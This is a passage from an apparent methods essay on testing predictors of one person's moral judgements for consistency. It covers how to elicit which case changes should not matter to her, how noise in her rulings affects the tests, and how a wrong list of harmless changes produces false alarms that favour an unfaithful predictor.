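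Enforcing fairness can make predictions less accurate, because two defendants whom a student wants to treat alike may differ in whether they reoffend. But if a transformation really belongs in Ana's invariance set, her considered judgements already satisfy the constraint, so a perfect predictor of those judgements loses no accuracy by obeying it. If enforcing the constraints makes the predictor worse at matching verdicts that Ana has confirmed, one of her rulings or verdicts may be mistaken, or the predictor may be too simple to fit them all.

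This gives the tester a way to find rulings worth checking. When Jung and colleagues pooled all 1,432 student constraints, they found that about a quarter accounted for all the lost accuracy. An algorithm's designer might drop those constraints, but Ana's tester should ask her about them again.

It may also help to ask Ana how large a difference she would accept. In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), 60 people each saw 200 pairs of defendants who already counted as similar, and judged whether the gap between the two defendants' scores was acceptable. If Ana's predictor gives "permissible" a probability of 51% for one wording and 49% for another, its verdict changes, but she might not consider that a serious inconsistency.

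The closest precedent for a personal invariance set comes from research on control tasks. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) showed users demonstrations of a task that had been altered to help them identify which features were irrelevant to them. They then trained the system on examples in which those features varied, so that it would learn to ignore them. This makes sense only if the users are right about which features are irrelevant, so Ana's tester would need to check her list against new rulings before anyone trained a predictor on it.

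### What people say about kidney patients

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about which facts should count when two patients need the same kidney. The participants disagreed about whether children, criminal records or obesity were relevant. They also differed in how they used the facts they agreed were relevant.

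One participant cared whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. For this person, changing "one child" to "two children" belongs in the invariance set, but changing "no children" to "one child" doesn't. Others ignored small differences in waiting time, or thought waiting time mattered only after about five years. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Half of the participants used thresholds or something like them, so a tester who wrote only "waiting time matters" would leave out most of what they said.

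The tester should therefore ask about close cases. Ana may say that swapping an act for an omission makes no difference when a deer is in agony, but the swap may matter to her when the deer has a fair chance of recovering.

A person may not know their own thresholds. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes models that use a person's choices to learn how that person processes each feature, and reports that the models were accurate on Boerstler and colleagues' data. A tester could use such a model to suggest a threshold to Ana, but she would still have to say whether she endorsed it.

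While explaining themselves, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work, then found that it influenced a decision "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it seemed to indicate quality of life. A questionnaire that only collected a list of irrelevant features would have recorded only their first opinion.

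People can also list too many relevant features. A later study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), compared how important people said each feature was with how much it seemed to affect their choices. The gap was largest among people who gave the most stable answers. They relied on few features but reported that more were relevant. The difference between groups was only just significant, and it didn't appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

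If Ana lists too many features as relevant, her invariance set will be too small and the tests will miss errors. But the tester shouldn't remove a feature just because it had little effect on her answers, since she might use it only to break ties. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they want from AI responses with what they reward, considers several reasons the two might differ: people may have limited insight into their own priorities, researchers may measure a feature differently from how people perceive it, or a feature's importance may depend on the request.

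### How much an unsteady person can tell us

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people compared kidney patients in three to five sessions, and on average they changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. In the second experiment of the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, only five of the 52 people analysed never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

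Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session's 60 answers and used it to predict every possible comparison. In the second experiment, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. People are probably more consistent than this small gap suggests, because the models of the same person each used one session, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Models based on fewer answers contain more random error. Even models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed only 88.6% of the time.

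This noise limits what the tester can learn by comparing Ana's verdicts. By the earlier calculation, two answers to the same difficult question might differ 24% of the time. If a swap really changed her judgement in about one case in five, she would answer the two versions differently about 34% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 120 pairs for that one transformation, even if they knew the 24% rate exactly. Easier cases have less noise, but a swap is also less likely to change her verdict on them.

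Asking Ana directly whether a difference matters takes fewer cases, but her rulings can vary too. If she says a change is irrelevant in 18 of 20 pairs, the two exceptions may be genuine, or she may have been tired. The tester can't tell which from a single round.

Repeating the questions isn't enough, because some changes of mind are improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that many people in the later study relied more and more on their most important feature. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and they recommend also collecting people's reasons.

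### A protocol for one person

The following protocol combines these methods with the side-by-side review and placebos from the Cornell study. It is a new proposal, and nobody has tested it.

1. The tester lists candidate transformations, each with the range of cases it covers, and Ana adds any that she thinks are missing.
2. The tester draws cases at random from each range, leaving out any that are too clear for a small change to affect. Ana judges the two versions on different days. She then sees them together and says whether the verdicts must match, may differ in one direction or may differ either way. She can also say that she doesn't know.
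3. Ana gives her reason in her own words before the tester suggests any.
4. The tester mixes in placebos, including pairs with identical facts and pairs with a difference that plainly matters, such as morphine and water.
5. The tester turns Ana's reason into a rule and writes down what it predicts for 20 new pairs. Ana rules on these without a reminder of what she said before.
6. She rules on the same 20 pairs again at least three weeks later. If a ruling changes, the tester asks whether she has a new reason.
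7. The tester stores a probability for each transformation instead of a yes or no.

The second round has a similar purpose to the repeated sampling in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which tries to capture deeply held views about kidney allocation rather than fleeting ones. If Ana has a new reason that she stands by, the tester uses her new ruling. Otherwise, the pair is unsettled and doesn't count.

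If n pairs are settled, and Ana says that the verdicts must match in s of them, the probability that they must match in a new pair is estimated as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, never gives 0 or 1, which is appropriate after only 20 pairs. Under the strict definition, one genuine exception keeps a transformation out of Ana's invariance set for that range of cases. The tester can use the probability to estimate how likely the next pair is to fit the ruling, which is more useful when rulings are noisy and exceptions are rare.

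Counting only settled pairs removes much of the noise. Suppose each ruling is either "must match" or "may differ", and Ana gives the wrong one 10% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she rules correctly both times on 81% of pairs and wrongly both times on 1%, so only about one settled ruling in 80 is wrong. Her two rulings differ on the other 18%, so those pairs drop out. The calculation fails if she remembers her first answer, so the tester waits before asking again. The tester should also record how many pairs drop out, because they may be the hardest ones.

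### Ana's rulings

Here is what the protocol might produce for Ana. All the figures are invented, and each row starts with 20 new pairs.

| Transformation | Range of cases | Settled pairs | Must match | May differ in one direction | Probability that a new pair must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Computer-written rewordings that keep everyone's purpose the same | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0.90 |
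| Order of options | All the cases in the test | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Act for omission | Deaths and serious injuries | 17 | 2 | 15 | 0.16 |
| Intended for foreseen harm | Deaths and serious injuries | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.43 |

Ana thinks paraphrases shouldn't matter when a computer has chosen the words. Her one exception is a story in which the dying man "asked" the nurse for more morphine in one version and "begged" for it in the other. She says begging suggests worse pain and makes a large dose easier to excuse. The tester can exclude rewordings that make someone's suffering sound worse, but needs new pairs to test that rule.

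The order of the options changed two of Ana's verdicts. She called both changes slips when she saw them, and both times she ruled order irrelevant in all 20 new pairs. A tester who relied only on her verdicts might have concluded that order mattered to her.

Ana's reason for treating acts and omissions differently is that "I'd be the one starting it". This predicts that she will find acts harder to justify, and she does in 15 of the 17 settled pairs. In the other two, a nurse either gives a fatal overdose of insulin or withholds insulin that a patient needs, and a father either poisons his baby or stops feeding it. Ana says that people who have a duty to look after someone can't excuse themselves by doing nothing. The tester should test such cases as a separate range. Ana never says that an omission could be worse than the matching act, so by the same formula the probability that a new pair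 fits the directional rule is 18/19, or about 0.95.

Her rulings on intended and foreseen harm are much less settled. At first she can't explain why she judges Evan, who needs the man to be hit, more harshly than Dennis, who doesn't. When the tester suggests two reasons, she accepts this difference and rejects an irrelevant one about the number of deaths. But she then changes her ruling on eight of the 20 new pairs. If her mistakes are random, she gives the wrong ruling about 28% of the time, and roughly one in eight of the rulings she didn't change is also wrong. A probability of 0.43 means that the tester doesn't yet know how she would rule on the next pair, not that the difference matters slightly to her.

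The tester can now run an invariance test for paraphrases and the order of options, and a directional test for acts and omissions where nobody has a duty of care. If the predictor's verdict changes when harm is foreseen rather than intended, the tester shouldn't count that against the predictor until Ana has considered more cases.

Ana would need about two hours and 40 minutes to make the 160 rulings on the new pairs, at a minute each. The first comparisons and placebos would add to that, so the tester should spread the work over several sessions. The tester should also date the record, because her judgements may change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, for the least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually made more errors as the person answered more questions, even though the study lasted only days. If Ana's rulings have changed when she reviews a few of them a year later,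 the tester should repeat the procedure before trusting any new flags.

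## A worked example: how a wrong invariance set produces false alarms

Suppose Ana's tester had skipped all those sessions and assumed that swapping an act for an omission should never change a verdict, which is the assumption behind OMIT's scoring. A short calculation shows how this would affect the test. All the numbers about Ana and her predictors are invented.

The test has 100 pairs of cases. A computer made the second case in each pair by changing the first. It paraphrased the case in 40 pairs, reversed the order of the options in 40, and swapped an act for an omission in 20. Paraphrasing and reordering never change Ana's considered judgement of these cases. The swap changes it in eight of the 20 pairs, where she would allow a death but not bring it about. In the other 12, the reasons on one side are strong enough that she gives the same verdict either way.

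The noise floor is 5%, meaning that in one pair out of 20, a random slip changes whether the two verdicts match.

The tester has to choose between two predictors. One is faithful and, apart from slips, always gives Ana's considered judgement. The other ignores her distinction between acts and omissions, so it is wrong about one version in each of the eight pairs where her judgement changes, but it is otherwise just as good.

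If the tester flags every changed verdict, the expected number of flags for the faithful predictor is:

80 × 0.05 + 20 × (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 4 + 8.2 = 12.2

The 4 comes from slips on paraphrases and reordered options. In the brackets, 0.4 × 0.95 covers the swaps that change Ana's judgement, where the faithful predictor changes its verdict unless it slips, and 0.6 × 0.05 covers slips on the other swaps. The erasing predictor changes its verdict only when it slips, so it gets 100 × 0.05 = 5 flags.

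The wrong list caused 7.6 false alarms among the faithful predictor's 12.2 flags. The other 4.6 flags are slips. The erasing predictor has no false alarms but 7.6 misses, because it passes nearly all of the eight pairs in which one of its verdicts is wrong.

The tester therefore sees pass rates of about 88% and 95%, and concludes that the erasing predictor represents Ana better. This isn't bad luck. If the slips are independent, the erasing predictor will get fewer flags about 98 times out of 100. A bigger test would only make the wrong conclusion more certain, since the faithful predictor's expected handicap is

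n × r × (1 − 2f)

where n is the number of swaps, r is the share of them that change Ana's judgement, and f is the noise floor. Here it is 20 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 7.2 flags. The more often Ana's view affects her verdicts, the worse a faithful predictor of them scores.

### Choosing or training a predictor by its score

A developer who built ten versions of the predictor and kept the one with the fewest flags would tend to keep one without Ana's distinction. An update could also remove the distinction. Terragni recommends running metamorphic tests whenever a model or its prompt changes and watching for drift in the failure rate. That is sensible, but if the flags fell from 12 to 5 after an update, most developers would see an improvement, even though the predictor might simply have stopped reflecting Ana's view.

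Training on the score would remove the act-omission distinction more directly. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a family of methods that encourage a model to stay stable across clean and altered versions of the same input, without teaching it a new target behaviour. If the altered versions include act-omission swaps, the model can become more stable across them only by losing the distinction. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) aims to make a model's output insensitive to features that have no causal bearing on it, while having the model recognise when context is relevant. For Ana's predictor, someone has to decide which features are relevant to her judgement before training the predictor to ignore the others.

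Cho and colleagues suggest that some false alarms matter less when an automated pipeline uses the flags for further training. That may be true if the false alarms are scattered, so that their effects mostly cancel out. Ana's false alarms wouldn't, because they would all push the model towards treating acts and omissions alike.

Researchers have seen this happen in image recognition. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks can be too invariant to changes that matter, as well as too sensitive to changes that don't. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then studied models that read handwritten digits. Developers had trained some of these to keep their answer under any sufficiently small change to the pixels, assuming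 that such a change never turns one digit into another.

Tramèr and colleagues found small changes that altered which digit people saw. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but models trained to ignore small changes still read it as a 3. One model had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under any change up to a certain size. Within that limit, it agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The researchers chose these images to make models disagree with people, so we can't infer much about ordinary use from the percentages. But models that scored higher on the standard robustness measure disagreed with people more often about these images.

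They also prove that building a similarity measure that always puts images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits is as hard as building a perfect digit reader. Something similar holds for Ana. If a tester knew, for every pair of cases, whether her yes-or-no verdicts match, a single confirmed verdict would reveal all the others. So the tester shouldn't expect to have a complete and correct list before having a nearly perfect predictor, and will have to work with a list that is partly wrong.

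### Leaving out too much

If the tester drops every transformation that anyone disputes, the false alarms disappear, but the test can no longer tell the two predictors apart. Without the 20 swaps, both get 4 flags.

Dropping a transformation that is irrelevant does more harm. A tester who took Ana's two slips at face value, for instance, might leave out the order of the options. Suppose a third predictor reproduces all of Ana's views but is biased towards whichever option comes first, so that reversing the order changes 30% of its verdicts. With the reordered pairs in the test, it gets 40 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.05 = 14 flags on the 80 pairs, compared with 4 for the faithful predictor. Without them, each gets 2 flags on the 40 paraphrases. The test then misses the third predictor's 12 flags on reordered pairs, each of which would have marked a wrong verdict.

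An empty list never produces a false alarm, so avoiding false alarms can't be the only aim. *GenMorph* (2023) describes a tool that writes metamorphic relations automatically. The tool looks for relations with no false positives and, among those, the fewest false negatives. It counts false positives against what a program actually does, which may differ from what its developers intended. Doing the same for Ana would mean fitting the list to her raw answers, and her two slips would then be enough to remove order from it.

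Automatic filters involve the same trade-off. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) altered texts to test small models that classify film reviews, news stories and software reports. They filtered the altered texts by checking whether the original and altered versions implied each other and whether the altered version still read naturally. When they deleted the most influential word from film reviews, one model changed its prediction in 17.57% of cases before filtering and 1.71% afterwards. Most of the apparent failures came from edits that had damaged the text or its meaning.

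They then had people check a sample. Of the 189 texts that the meaning filter had accepted, 179 kept their original label, but so did 66 of the 108 it had rejected. The filter therefore discarded about 27% of the usable tests. Chen and Besenk think this is the right balance when false positives are the bigger worry. The filter is still lenient by ordinary standards. One of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the new text scores well enough to pass.

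In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) tested language models that act as judges, scoring texts for qualities such as faithfulness to a source. A change of formatting should not affect a score for faithfulness, but it may matter to a score for professionalism. When they applied an existing library of seven tests to five such qualities, only 25 of the 35 combinations of test and quality were suitable. They built a system that designs tests for each quality separately.

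Ludwick and Hsiao used each set of tests to rank 11 models as judges of faithfulness, then compared the rankings with one based on human labels. The correlation was 0.85 for the tailored tests and 0.10 for the fixed library. They had already removed the unsuitable tests from the comparison, so those don't explain the difference. Good and poor judges passed the remaining library tests at similarly high rates, so even a set of valid tests can fail to measure much. However, the tailored set had three times as many cases (165 against 55), which would help it, and a panel of language model runs decided which tests were valid.

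### What a directional test has to require

Once the tester accepts that Ana holds the distinction, the obvious replacement is the one-directional test. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the erasing predictor, because two identical verdicts never differ in the wrong direction. If slips on matching verdicts are split evenly between the two directions, the faithful predictor gets 0.3 flags on the 20 swaps and the erasing predictor gets 0.5.

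Ludwick and Hsiao's example test for toxicity judges has the same gap. It takes a dull report about a neighbourhood programme and adds a sentence comparing the local association to "a daycare room". The toxicity score must not fall by more than a small allowance for noise. A judge that didn't notice the insult would meet that condition.

Ribeiro and colleagues define directional tests more broadly, so that the tester can require a change as well as forbid one. Ana's tester can do this by asking her to judge both versions of the 20 swaps. For eight of them she rules that the verdicts must differ, which is a stronger ruling than "may differ in one direction". For the other 12 she rules that they must match. The tester then flags a predictor whenever it breaks either kind of ruling:

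| Expected flags | Faithful predictor | Erasing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Eight swaps where the verdict must change in Ana's direction | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Twelve swaps where the verdicts must match | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Eighty paraphrases and reordered options | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 12.4 |

The totals are nearly the reverse of the original ones. The 12 matching pairs would catch a predictor that labels every act wrong and every omission acceptable, which would score perfectly on the first row.

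This test takes more work because Ana has to supply 40 verdicts. The tester can reuse them for every new version of the predictor, but a developer who knows which pairs are in the test could train on them, so it would be wise to keep some of the pairs secret.

### How common false alarms are in practice

Published studies of metamorphic testing suggest that testers should expect many false alarms even when nobody's moral views are at stake. When Cho and colleagues checked flags by hand, about 38% were not real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used in that study, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the transformation and the task. Cho and colleagues also collected rates from 15 earlier studies of language software. These ranged from 0% to 57%, with the highest in machine translation. Terragni concludes that large language models make the problem neither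 worse nor better.

These rates are the shares of flags that are false, so they depend on the model as well as the test. Ana's faithful predictor has 7.6 false alarms among 12.2 flags, or 62%. The predictor that leans towards the first option would get 22.2 flags from the same faulty test, and the same 7.6 false alarms would be only 34% of them. As a predictor improves, its real faults disappear but the false alarms stay, so a tester should trust each flag less. Cho and colleagues found similar shares for all three of their models, but those models had fairly similar flag rates, from 14% to 21% of tests.

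Testers also disagree about which changes are harmless. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) treats "good" and "great" as having the same meaning in a film review, although Cho and colleagues doubt that such swaps are always harmless. The assumption is fairly safe if the model only answers "positive" or "negative", but much less so if it gives a score out of ten. Similarly, a swap might make Ana think worse of the nurse without changing her verdict, so a list of harmless changes that works for verdicts may fail for ratings.

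Ludwick and Hsiao count a test as valid if it passes three checks: the planned change suits the quality under test, the new text actually makes that change, and the expected result applies to this particular text. In their system, 81% of the planned tests passed the first check, and 71% of the cases written for those passed the second. Nearly all of those passed the third, which left 57% of the candidates. The first check is the hardest to apply to Ana. Ludwick and Hsiao could compare each plan with a written description of what the judge was supposed to measure, but nobody has such a description of Ana's moral views.

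### How much one flag shows when the list is uncertain

Let q now stand for the probability that a transformation belongs in Ana's invariance set. If it does, a faithful predictor changes its verdict 5% of the time. If it doesn't, assume that it matters as often as the act-omission swap does, so that a faithful predictor changes its verdict 41% of the time (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05). Suppose an unfaithful predictor is simply erratic and changes its verdict 30% of the time whatever the transformation. The strength of a changed verdict as evidence of unfaithfulness is then

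0.30 / (0.05q + 0.41(1 − q))

With q = 1, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, so a tester who had thought the two kinds of predictor equally likely should be about 86% sure that this one is unfaithful. With q = 0.5, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.23, or about 1.3, and the tester should be only about 57% sure. If q is below about 0.31, a changed verdict is evidence that the predictor is faithful.

The tester can use the probabilities from Ana's sessions, although they describe the next pair rather than the whole transformation. As evidence of a fault, a changed verdict counts by a factor of about 4.4 for the order of options (probability 0.95), 3.5 for a paraphrase (0.90) and 1.2 for intended versus foreseen harm (0.43). A flag for that last change is hardly worth investigating as a fault, though it might be worth showing to Ana.

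These factors shouldn't be multiplied for every flag, because any doubt about whether the swap belongs on the list affects all 20 pairs together. Suppose a predictor changes its verdict on eight of the pairs and q is 0.5. Treating the pairs as separate evidence makes the erratic predictor 2.7 times as likely as the faithful one. The correct factor is about 1.3, because eight changes are just what we would expect from a faithful predictor if the swap matters to Ana.

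The 30% is also an assumption, and changing it can reverse the result. The erasing predictor changes its verdict only 5% of the time. If the tester is looking for that kind of predictor, a changed verdict on a swap with q = 0.5 is evidence for the faithful predictor, which is 4.6 times as likely (0.23 / 0.05) to produce one. The tester therefore has to specify which kind of unfaithful predictor they are looking for before interpreting a flag.

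### Handling the flags

There are several ways to reduce the damage from a doubtful list without asking Ana for 40 more verdicts. They lead to very different scores for the two predictors:

| What the tester reports | Faithful predictor | Erasing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| All flags together | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| Flags on paraphrases, order and swaps separately | 2, 2 and 8.2 | 2, 2 and 1 |
| Flags weighted by the probabilities from Ana's sessions | 5.0 | 3.9 |
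| Flags above the noise floor | 7.2 | 0 |
| Flags left after Ana has correctly ruled on each one | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Separate scores take little effort to produce and should be the default. Here they show that the two predictors differ only on the swaps, so the tester knows what to ask Ana about, though the scores don't show which predictor is right. *LLMORPH* reports a wide range of false-positive rates, which is another reason not to combine the scores into one number.

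Weighting each flag by q is harder to recommend on its own. It resembles a suggestion by Cho and colleagues that testers estimate their confidence in each transformation and filter out or postpone the doubtful flags. But any weight above zero still penalises the faithful predictor for reproducing Ana's distinction. With the recorded probability of 0.16 for swaps, its disadvantage shrinks from 7.2 flags to about 1.2, and the erasing predictor still wins. The factors calculated from q avoid this because they can count a changed verdict in a predictor's favour, but only if the tester considers the right rival.

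Subtracting the noise floor makes matters worse because it removes the slips and leaves the false alarms, so the erasing predictor looks perfect. Repeating the test has the same problem. If the tester runs every pair twice and keeps only the flags that appear both times, the slips almost vanish, and about 97% of the faithful predictor's remaining flags are false alarms. Similarly, when Cho and colleagues reran failed tests, false alarms due to a bad transformation recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for real faults.

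Using one noise floor for all cases is also too simple. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that edits most often changed a model's verdict on the dilemmas where its verdicts varied most when it was asked repeatedly. If Ana's swaps are mostly hard cases, their noise floor could be well above 5%, and the tester should measure it on those cases.

The tester should ask Ana about each flagged pair and also about some of the pairs that passed. Only about 12 pairs are flagged, and if she ruled on them correctly, the tester could withdraw all 7.6 false alarms. But the two predictors would then be practically tied, because the erasing predictor's mistakes are in pairs that passed. It passes 19 of the 20 swaps, and in 7.6 of those it is wrong about one version, so showing Ana ten of the 19 at random would reveal about four of its mistakes.

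Ana may also be swayed if she learns that a pair is on her screen because a computer failed a test, since she may assume that the two answers ought to match. Suppose she gives up her distinction in one flagged swap out of five for this reason. About 1.5 false alarms would then remain, and the faithful predictor would again do worse, with 6.1 flags against 5. One in five is plausible, given how often Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants gave in to a principle, sensible or not. The pairs that the predictor passed can serve as placebos, provided that the tester doesn't reveal which pairs are which or what the predictor answered.

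Before asking Ana about a flag, the tester should check that the computer made the intended change and run the pair again. Looking for what the remaining flags have in common may also help. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) observes that interpreting a broken relation was still entirely manual, and proposes automating part of it with rule mining, which searches the results for patterns. Eight of the faithful predictor's 12 flags involve a swap between act and omission. Asking Ana one question about that pattern would be more useful than asking eight separate ones, provided the tester then tries her answer on new pairs.

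New pairs are necessary because a repair often fits only the examples that prompted it. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that added spaces to the end of YAML files, which store settings and other data, and flagged any difference. In some files the spaces became part of the content, which caused false alarms. Restricting the test to files that end with a line break, as ChatGPT suggested, stopped those false alarms but not others. Ana's tester has already excluded paraphrases like the one in which the dying man "begged" for morphine, but the next false alarm might come from one in which he asks politely.
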